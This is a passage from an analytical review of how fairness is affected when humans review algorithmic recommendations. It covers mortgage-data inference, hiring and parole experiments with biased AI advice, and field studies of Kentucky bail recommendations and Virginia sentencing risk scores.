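People often try to make a model fairer by removing the protected trait from its inputs. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this gives lenders and regulators false hope, because the other data often reveal the trait. She used all the other data in Boston-area mortgage applications to predict borrowers' marital status and whether they were older than the local median. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, her predictions scored 0.9 for marital status and 0.84 for age.

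Hiding a trait from a model can also widen the gap between groups. If having more children predicted default only among white borrowers, a model without data on race would treat having more children as a sign of risk for all borrowers. Gillis proposes that regulators test the results of lending algorithms instead of restricting their inputs.

The problem changes again when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models someone who starts with a belief about how two groups differ and revises it after seeing a tool's prediction. For example, a recruiter might believe that men will outscore women by 10 points on a job test, when the true difference is 2. If the tool does not use sex in its predictions, it gives her one average for everybody. That may correct her view of applicants in general, but she learns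 nothing about the difference between men and women, so she still rates the men 10 points higher.

If the tool instead gives her separate averages for men and women, the gap in her ratings will on average be a mixture of her belief and the data:

gap = (1 − w) · 10 + w · 2, where w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

The number of past cases is n, half involving men and half involving women. The variance of individual scores is σ², and τ² measures how unsure she is about each group's average. With 96 past cases, σ² = 400 and τ² = 25, the weight w is 1,200 / 1,600 = 0.75, and the gap falls to 4 points. If she were completely certain of her belief, τ² and w would both be zero, and neither version of the tool would change her ratings.

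An employer that acted on the predictions automatically would get the opposite result. The tool that ignores sex would produce no gap, and the one that uses it would produce a gap of about 2 points. So a design that narrows the gap when the tool decides can widen it when a biased person decides, and an auditor who tests only the tool would recommend the wrong design.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, which only partly supports the model. They asked 1,241 online participants to estimate how well people had done on a maths test, given each person's age, sex and education and an average score for similar test-takers. Women had done slightly better than men. Participants who saw averages for both sexes combined rated men higher, while those who saw separate averages rated men and women about the same.

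The researchers weighted those results to match the actual mix of test-takers. When they compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the combined averages already rated the sexes about equally, and separate averages increased the difference. The participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to women's scores rather than marked women down for their sex. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Using separate averages in lending could also be illegal, because US credit law forbids lenders to set prices by sex even where sex helps to predict default.

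### What follows for audits and for reviewers

This argument weakens the case for model audits. A good ratio describes only one stage, at one cut-off, for one set of applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, compare relying on it to judging a whole dish by one ingredient. They work for a firm that sells broader audits, so they have an interest in making this point, but the example of the 200 men and 140 women supports it independently.

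The argument still requires measurement, because someone has to count the people on the shortlist to find the ratio of 0.7, and that count is a process audit. Dwork and colleagues note that auditing only the final result would catch much of the unfairness but would not show the designers of each stage what to change. It would also tie the company to the process it had tested, although employers often need to change later stages such as pay. An employer therefore needs the ratio for each stage as well as for the whole process.

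The argument weakens the case for human review as much as the case for audits. The recruiters in the example were already watching over the tool and could turn down anyone it recommended, and their rejections created the gap. Schwartz and colleagues call it "a problematic assumption" that a person can oversee an algorithm effectively and objectively. They warn that experts may use a tool's apparent objectivity as cover for their own biases, and that making people aware of a bias does not ensure they can control it. They still consider human involvement a useful safeguard, provided the organisation gives it substantial support.

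Some rules require both human review and algorithmic testing but don't test the decisions that result. *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), an essay by Gillis for the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines Canada's directive on automated decisions, Washington State's facial recognition law and the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. All three gave people the power to decide or to override the algorithm, but required testing only of the algorithm. An agency could comply without measuring what its staff did with the output. Gillis recommends that regulators assess the decisions people and algorithms make together.

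### What a better model can still fix

Some bias is in the model itself, where engineers can find it. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* cites the best-known case, in which an internal Amazon recruiting tool learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's".

An auditor can expose a fault like that by changing the one word and scoring the CV again. This 2026 paper recommends that kind of test, which doesn't require reforming the whole hiring process first.

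Engineers also have ways to reduce bias during training. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists two free toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and two methods such toolkits offer. Reweighing gives some training examples more influence, so that group membership is no longer correlated with good or bad outcomes. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first until those predictions fail. Sometimes the simplest remedy is to replace the model, as British police did with a biased face-matching algorithm.

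Some recent models already do well on narrow tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a study by Pavlopoulos with 30,384 evaluations of paired CVs, which found almost no effect of race or gender apart from small effects for some models in some contexts. The review adds that no such study is a "portable fairness certificate", which repeats the systemic argument, but an employer would still rather start with an even-handed tool than a biased one.

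Bower and colleagues point out that later stages of selection cannot always correct an imbalance from an earlier one, so it matters that the tool treats men and women evenly from the start. If a tool advances 500 men and only 100 women, and the recruiters have 340 places on the shortlist, they could take every woman and 240 places would still be left for men, a ratio of women to men of 0.42. Schwartz and colleagues, who want more attention to people and institutions, also call technical remedies vital.

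Blaming "the system" can also leave nobody responsible. In Barcelona the vendor, the agency's analysts and the employers each controlled part of the process, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate their effects. Any of them could blame the others. An American job applicant who sued would struggle to show which practice caused the disparity.

Results for each stage make this excuse harder to use. Ratios of 1.0 for the tool and 0.7 for the shortlist point to the recruiters and their manager, while a gap that appears only at a cut-off of 80 points to whoever chose 80. Where the causes can't be separated, as with the teams and promotions, a law could hold the deployer responsible for the whole result. The deployer chose the tool, set the cut-off and employs the recruiters, and it can more easily demand records from the vendor than any applicant can.

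## Experiments in which people review biased recommendations

A deployer that has to answer for the whole result needs to know how its reviewers use a tool's advice. It may not be able to learn this from its own records, because they don't show what the recruiters would have decided without the tool or with a fairer one. Researchers can find out by giving some people biased advice, others even-handed advice and others none, and comparing their choices. In one large hiring experiment, professionals in Italy and Germany mostly disregarded the tool. In another, Americans recruited online usually followed its recommendations, but neither group reliably removed the tool's bias.

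### Professionals who hardly used the advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission wanted to know whether people discriminate less with unbiased advice, and more with biased advice, than they would alone. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking and were split about evenly between the two professions and between two countries.

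The reviewers chose between real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had done two tasks online in February 2023. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after it had grown to 300 points. They also gave their age, sex, nationality, education and income, and answered questions about their motivation. The researchers turned those answers into an "interview score".

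The researchers used these results to train tools that predict who will solve many sums or repay a lot. The discriminatory tools used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. For the fair versions, the researchers first tried reweighing the training examples, but they could not deal with sex and nationality at the same time, so they left both out of the inputs. "Fair" therefore means only that the tools were not given those two traits. As Gillis argues about lending, this does not guarantee equal results across groups.

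In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a fair tool and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had repaid more. Before they started, participants stated which characteristics mattered to them and which kind of applicant they preferred.

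The tool gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for every characteristic. Participants with the discriminatory version could see, for example, a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female". The researchers also warned them that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate, a plainer warning than recruiters would usually get at work.

Even when the tool graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, has described the results in two ways. *Fair decision-making* (2024) says that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the tool was fair.

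Both descriptions probably refer to the same result. With only two applicants to choose from, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. Suppose a participant follows the tool in a share f of cases and otherwise picks either applicant with equal probability. Then:

agreement = f + (1 − f) / 2

Agreement of 55% gives f = 0.1, so the advice decided roughly one choice in ten. Participants followed the two tools equally often because they followed neither much. The advice still had some effect after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics.

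Participants would have earned more by following the tools' recommendations. Bankers with the discriminatory tool chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid 120. Bankers with the fair tool chose applicants who repaid 107, while its recommended applicants repaid 115. Human resources staff hired people who solved about 60 sums, compared with 65 for the discriminatory tool's choices and 61 for the fair tool's. Professionals without advice did no better than someone choosing at random. The professionals had exactly the same six facts as the tools, and Green's doubts about reviewers are most persuasive in that situation.

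### What happened to their biases

Participants without advice favoured women over men, and Germans over Italians. The researchers report that fair advice reduced gender bias, which here means bias against men.

The discriminatory tool pushed choices towards men, but the team's accounts of the result differ. According to the report's detailed analysis, the tool partly offset the existing preference for women, making choices more even overall, although male participants ended up favouring men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, describes the outcome as discrimination against women. If the detailed analysis is right, an auditor who looked only at the final choices might have preferred the biased tool to no tool.

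The results for nationality are easier to interpret. Without a tool, German participants favoured Germans, while Italian participants did not discriminate by nationality. The fair tool did not change the Germans' bias. The discriminatory tool made both groups less likely to choose Italians, but it affected the Italian participants more, and they came to disadvantage other Italians.

Participants who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong with no tool, a fair tool and a discriminatory one. Fair advice could shift the average choice, but it did not narrow the gap between the choices of prejudiced and unprejudiced reviewers.

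Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the economist T. A. Khan's worry that an accurate and unbiased tool might help people discriminate more precisely. In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. A manager who prefers men will hire the woman only if she is better by at least two points. With a perfect tool, he sees that she is better by only one point and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge their work as 8 and 5 and hire the woman by mistake. The experiment showed no clear sign of this effect.

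Afterwards, participants rated the fair and discriminatory tools as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which they were using. Participants who thought they had relied on the tool also did not follow it more often than others did. A company may therefore learn very little by asking its recruiters how critically they use a tool.

### The interviews

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven of them later joined workshops. These volunteers liked using AI to process data but were less keen on letting it guide decisions, and they doubted it could judge how well someone had done in an interview. They also believed they were better than the tool at weighing an applicant's characteristics together. The researchers suspect that the tool may in fact be better at this, and that their own simplified display made it look cruder than it was.

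The interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own views of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also asked for guidance on when to override the tool and feedback on how their choices turned out.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are. But their answers suggest a problem that closer attention would not solve, because a reviewer may recognise a biased recommendation and still think objecting to it is not part of the job.

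The experiment also differed from ordinary hiring. Participants chose workers for their speed at adding single digits, which personnel managers do not usually do, and they could not read a CV or ask a question. The rules were hard to follow, and the researchers excluded about a third of the people who started because they failed questions about how the experiment worked. Some of those who remained may have ignored the advice because they found the display confusing.

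### Americans who usually followed it

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested racial bias with a task closer to ordinary CV screening. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited through an online research platform. Few were hiring specialists, though many had some experience of recruiting or managing staff.

The study covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. The researchers had a language model write the work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four most evenly matched for each job. They added names and memberships in student and cultural associations to suggest each candidate's race. All the candidates were men.

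In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. A participant who did not choose him had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group had the majority.

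Each participant completed four scenarios, the first without advice. The other three, in random order, had balanced, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Balanced advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In that scenario, giving the favoured group a majority meant accepting both recommendations.

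The researchers simulated the tool's recommendations, but took the moderate levels of bias from a test of how three real language models ranked the CVs. They also reversed the direction of this bias, so that some participants saw a tool favouring the groups the models had disfavoured.

The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

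| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no advice or balanced advice, participants showed no statistically clear preference by race. With moderately biased advice, they favoured White candidates about as often as the tool did. With severely biased advice, they resisted a little but still gave the favoured group a majority in 85% to 91% of scenarios. By the same arithmetic as before, 90% agreement means that the tool determined about four in five choices.

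The result is striking, but the four qualified candidates were equally good, so the files gave participants no reason to reject the advice. The tool also never recommended the unqualified candidate, which made it look competent. To object, a participant had to notice that both recommended candidates were the same race and decide that this mattered. Each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, much like a recruiter trying to detect a biased tool from a handful of files.

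The finding still matters. When an employer has far more suitable applicants than interview slots, a tool that decides between equally good candidates can exclude many people from one group. But the experiment does not show that reviewers would accept a worse candidate because a tool favored that candidate's race.

The researchers also excluded 15% of the scenarios because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in how often the tool recommended each group. That left 1,526 of the 2,300 scenarios.

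### Automation bias and selective adherence

The Washington results are a good fit for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For high-status jobs, the group favoured by severely biased advice won a majority about 90% of the time when that group was White and 91% when it was not. If participants had accepted only advice that matched common stereotypes about race and status, the second figure would have been much lower.

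Even participants who considered the recommendations poor changed their choices when they saw them. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by an average of about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the stereotypes and about 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding needs a separate test.

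Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prior view and rejecting it when it does not. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their own experiment behaved similarly. They report that participants followed the discriminatory tool more often when its preferences were like their own, and overrode the fair tool to favour the applicants they preferred. They describe the general reluctance to use the tool as algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it would lead to a better decision.

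The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A recruiter who prefers men will agree more often with a tool that favours men than with one that favours women, even if the recruiter never looks at the advice. To establish selective adherence, researchers need to show that the same advice has a stronger effect on people who already agree with it. In this experiment, participants' preferences had about the same influence with and without a tool, which suggests that preference and advice acted separately. The report is also inconsistent about whether the pro-German tool influenced German or Italian participants more.

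The professionals followed advice much less than the Americans did, for reasons that are unclear. The professionals chose between applicants who differed in education, income and other respects, so they had their own reasons for a choice. They had also just written down their preferences, they earned money for good choices, and one group received a warning about bias. The Americans had equally qualified candidates, a four-minute limit and a fixed payment. Professional experience may have contributed, although hiring experience did not help predict the Americans' choices. To find out which of these conditions mattered, an experiment would have to change them one at a time.

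For a company, the right amount of trust depends on where the bias is. Suppose that a biased source, either the tool or the reviewers, would advance 50% of men and 35% of equally qualified women, while the other would advance 50% of each. If reviewers let the tool decide in a fixed share of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, the impact ratios for women are:

| Source of the bias | Tool decides 10% of cases | Tool decides 80% of cases |
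|---|---|---|
| The tool | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| The reviewers | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Reviewers who distrust the tool protect women from its bias but not from their own, while reviewers who trust it do the opposite. Telling staff to rely on a tool more or less can therefore make hiring either fairer or less fair, and a manager cannot know which without measuring both the tool's recommendations and the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers could avoid this problem by following fair advice more readily than biased advice, but the professionals did not do this, even though they had every opportunity to tell the two apart.

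### Can training help?

One possible remedy is to make reviewers think about their own biases before they start. In the Washington experiment, participants took an implicit association test, a timed exercise that measures how quickly people link racial groups with words for high or low status. Many employers already use such tests in training. Participants took the test before screening the CVs in half of the experiment's conditions and afterwards in the other half.

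Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them in low-status jobs fell by 12.6%.

The order of the tasks changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall, including in scenarios without biased advice, so the experiment did not show that training made people 13% better at resisting a biased tool. None of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant. And if the tool itself favoured candidates who defied the stereotype, participants who shifted towards those candidates would be following its bias more closely.

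Taking the test first may also have revealed the experiment's purpose. The researchers had told participants that the study was about efficiency and whether people agreed with AI. Someone who has just spent five minutes sorting racial groups by status could guess that race mattered and choose accordingly. A recruiter who takes the same test once a year might behave differently by the following week. Test scores did not help predict anyone's choices, so if taking the test had an effect, it was probably by reminding people about stereotypes in general.

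Reminding people of the tool's bias might be more useful, though the evidence is mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which a tool favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on its advice less once they noticed the bias. But the professionals in the European experiment knew from the start that the discriminatory tool was biased and still followed it as often as the fair one.

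### Can explanations help?

Another approach is to show reviewers why a tool made its recommendation, or how biased it is. Jabbour and colleagues ran an early test of this in medicine, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

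Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had supposedly influenced the model. That difference was small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were experts in the task, so inexperience alone cannot explain why people accept biased advice.

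In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an AI's bias. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole in cases taken from the records behind the COMPAS risk tool. The researchers had altered the records so that Black and White candidates, and men and women, had matching criminal histories. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which factors contributed to the bias.

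Participants' decisions were about 60% accurate in all three conditions. The measured gap between their accuracy for Black and White candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the charts. The gap between men and women fell similarly. The researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

However, this experiment did not test whether people can catch a biased system. The researchers balanced the recommendations to be right half the time and to treat the groups alike. They used a random number generator to make up the bias shown in the charts, so participants who tried to correct for a "highly biased" recommendation were correcting for a bias that did not exist.

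There is also a simpler explanation for the shrinking gaps. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Consider a participant with no bias at all, who has a 60% chance of being right about every candidate. The binomial distribution gives the average gap that such a person would show:

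| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected by chance | Measured gap by race | Measured gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 points | 26.6 points | 24.5 points |
| With advice | 16 | 19.2 points | 16.7 points | 17.2 points |
| With advice and charts | 32 | 13.7 points | 11.1 points | 11.0 points |

People with no bias would have produced nearly the same pattern. These figures suggest that the different numbers of decisions distorted the results, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias, or that the participants were biased to begin with.

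The charts also appeared to make parole refusals more accurate. On average, 63% of a participant's refusals were correct with the charts, compared with 45% when participants worked alone. But half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants working alone were right about 60% of the time, so most of their refusals taken together must have been correct. The average could be 45% only if each person's percentage counted equally, however few refusals that person made. This distortion would shrink if each person made more decisions, whether or not the charts helped.

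Participants also found the system less usable with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for advice alone. They agreed with the AI slightly less often with the charts, in 57% of cases instead of 59%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A better test would use a tool with a known bias, tell some participants the truth about it, and give everyone the same number of cases.

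### Stakes, repetition and accountability

None of these participants made decisions that affected real people. The European professionals earned an average of about €6 for hiring and €4.40 for lending, on top of a fee for taking part, and the Americans in the Washington experiment received $8.65. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, but they might also make reviewers less willing to override a tool, since a manager may blame them if an override turns out badly. Experiments with small payments cannot show which effect is stronger.

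The participants also had little time to get to know the tools. The Washington participants saw three sets of recommendations, and the European professionals saw 12, without learning how any of their choices turned out. A recruiter who uses the same tool for a year may learn its typical mistakes or, as Spatola warns, become worse at spotting them. Researchers could run longer experiments, but they would have to decide what feedback to give, and real employers often never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

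Accountability is harder to reproduce in an experiment. No applicant in these experiments could appeal, and no participant had to defend a decision to a colleague or a court. The interviews suggest that an employer's instructions influence reviewers a great deal, but the researchers did not vary them. In future experiments, researchers could require some participants to explain each decision in writing, or tell them that someone would check their overrides for bias. They could also give reviewers information that the tool lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant. At least some of these conditions applied to judges who overruled risk scores and to recruiters who worked alongside an algorithm on a Danish job portal.

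## Field studies of judges and caseworkers who can overrule a score

A judge who overrules a risk score decides whether a real person goes to jail, and may face public criticism if someone she releases commits a crime. Researchers can rarely choose at random which judges see a score, so most rely on natural experiments, in which a new law or rule introduces a score or recommendation for only some cases. The change usually takes effect on a known date or applies only up to a certain score. If judges become more lenient after that date, but only in the cases the rule covers, the rule is the likely cause. Defendants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in leniency at that point probably comes from the recommendation.

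Letting judges overrule the score mostly did not make decisions more accurate or fairer between races in Kentucky, Virginia and a large mid-Atlantic city, but letting caseworkers overrule it seems to have helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail and describes the defendant and the incident. The judge decides in a few minutes, without the defendant on the call, whether to require money for release.

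*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied more than 130,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that time, officers calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. A missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a settled local address added two each. Someone with all four scored 13, and a past felony conviction would have raised that to 14. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard only the level, so they heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14.

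On 8 June 2011, a state law began recommending that judges demand no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright calls this "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the score. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases, so the law recommended far more leniency than judges had shown.

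Judges partly followed the scores. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, while the share for high-risk defendants hardly changed. The law also required police to stop arresting people for some minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because this could have changed the mix of cases.

She then compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those just below it received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the law, because judges treat "moderate" differently from "high" and because more of the defendants just above the cut-off have felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points.

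Even that may be slightly too much. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had used it before, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The jump in leniency there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio, 7.9 / 9.9, suggests that judges had used the level in about 80% of cases. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", then:

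effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 · L

L can be at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so the recommendation raised that rate by 30% to 40% for borderline cases.

### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky judges already had the risk levels, so a recommendation based on them gave judges no new facts about a defendant. Albright's explanation is that it gave them some protection from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that she was wrong to jail someone who would have behaved well. When the judge has a recommendation to release, Albright says in McKay's article, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

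Her model treats the judge as comparing two expected harms to the judge's reputation. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or committing a crime, and puts the blame she would face at 10 units. The expected harm from releasing him is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If demanding money would keep half of such defendants in jail, and she puts the harm from jailing someone at 3 units, the expected harm from demanding it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so she demands it. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected harm from releasing him falls to 1, and she lets him go even though her opinion of him has not changed.

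Albright checked this with defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero. Any judge could tell without the label that they were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason. A judge may follow a recommendation simply because the legislature passed it. Albright does not measure how much judges feared criticism and relies instead on anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Fear of blame also can't explain all deference to machines, since the Americans in the University of Washington experiment followed biased advice when nobody was going to blame them for ignoring it.

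If the account is right, a harsh recommendation should discourage overrides. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. So a judge who can see that a tool has overrated a defendant's risk may still not override it. The same could happen in hiring, because a manager can point to the score if a recruiter invites a low-scoring applicant who turns out badly, but nobody will ask her about the applicants she turned down.

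### Equal scores, unequal bail

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants, even though the law gave everyone with the same score the same recommendation. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The recommendations raised those rates by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. When defendants had the same score and it was low enough for a lenient recommendation, judges overrode the recommendation more often if the defendant was Black. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

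Albright's slides on the study compare what judges did with what would have happened if they had always followed the recommendations and required money bail from everyone rated high risk.

| | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the recommendations had decided | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points | 0.97 |
| What judges decided | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points | 0.80 |

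The recommendations would easily have passed a model audit, while the judges' decisions fall just below the four-fifths line. But if an auditor counts harsh decisions instead of lenient ones, the recommendations show the larger disparity. They alone would have left 8.5% of Black defendants and 5.2% of white defendants facing money bail, a ratio of 1.6. The judges required money bail from 63.3% and 54.0%, a ratio of 1.2. Black defendants had higher scores on average, mainly because of missed court dates and past convictions, and the ratio of harsh decisions makes that difference more visible. The comparison between people with the same score avoids this problem and is better evidence that the judges' responses added to the disparity.

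Most of the difference came from which judge a defendant faced. When Albright compared Black and white defendants before the same judge, the difference shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, whatever the defendant's race. A judge whose share was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less.

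Suppose that one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, another has 100 of each, and the judges in both grant lenient bail to 30% of each group. The first county's judge then follows new recommendations and raises the rate to 50% for both groups, while the second county's judge ignores them. Across the two counties, 48% of white defendants now get lenient bail, compared with 40% of Black defendants. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, so checking either judge's overrides for racial bias would find none, and the gap appears only when the two counties are counted together.

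Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from political criticism in racially mixed counties. To look for other explanations, she collected data on judges' race, sex, experience and elections, and on local crime and population. The evidence for her suggestion is indirect because judges were not randomly assigned to counties.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's scores were meant to keep low-risk people out of prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if they had no record of violence and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score used age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. The state set the cut-off to select the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. For them, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation,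 but judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score but systematically departed from it. The following details come from their 2019 working paper. Offenders just inside the cut-off for a recommended alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one. Overall, imprisonment did not fall, because people with higher scores received longer sentences. Reoffending did not reliably fall either, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

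The score did not include race, but Black defendants had substantially higher scores than others. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the scores were introduced and found no change in racial disparity statewide. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a tool that rated them as riskier did not necessarily widen the disparity. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants.

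Racial disparity grew, however, in the courts that responded most to the score. Stevenson and Doleac identified these courts by how much more lenient each judge was with offenders just inside the cut-off. The disparity grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Something similar happened in Kentucky. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, though, and may have put some courts in the wrong group.

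The working paper also simulates what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Racial disparity might have increased slightly, but that result changes with the method. The effect on people under 23 would have been much larger:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
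| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores. Judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame, and they remained lenient despite the scores. The 2024 article reports the same trade-off: strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

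Whether the judges were correcting a bias here depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only purpose is to prevent crime, they were ignoring good evidence about who would reoffend. If sentences should also reflect how much people are to blame, the judges were considering something relevant that the tool left out.

Virginia also offers some support for the idea that scores give judges cover. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence for those with high scores, yet average sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whom attack advertisements made famous in the 1980s. In interviews, judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for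 a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

### Measuring the quality of overrides

None of this shows how often a particular judge is right to depart from a score. Counting how many of the people she releases commit misconduct is not enough, because a more lenient judge releases riskier people and will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well.

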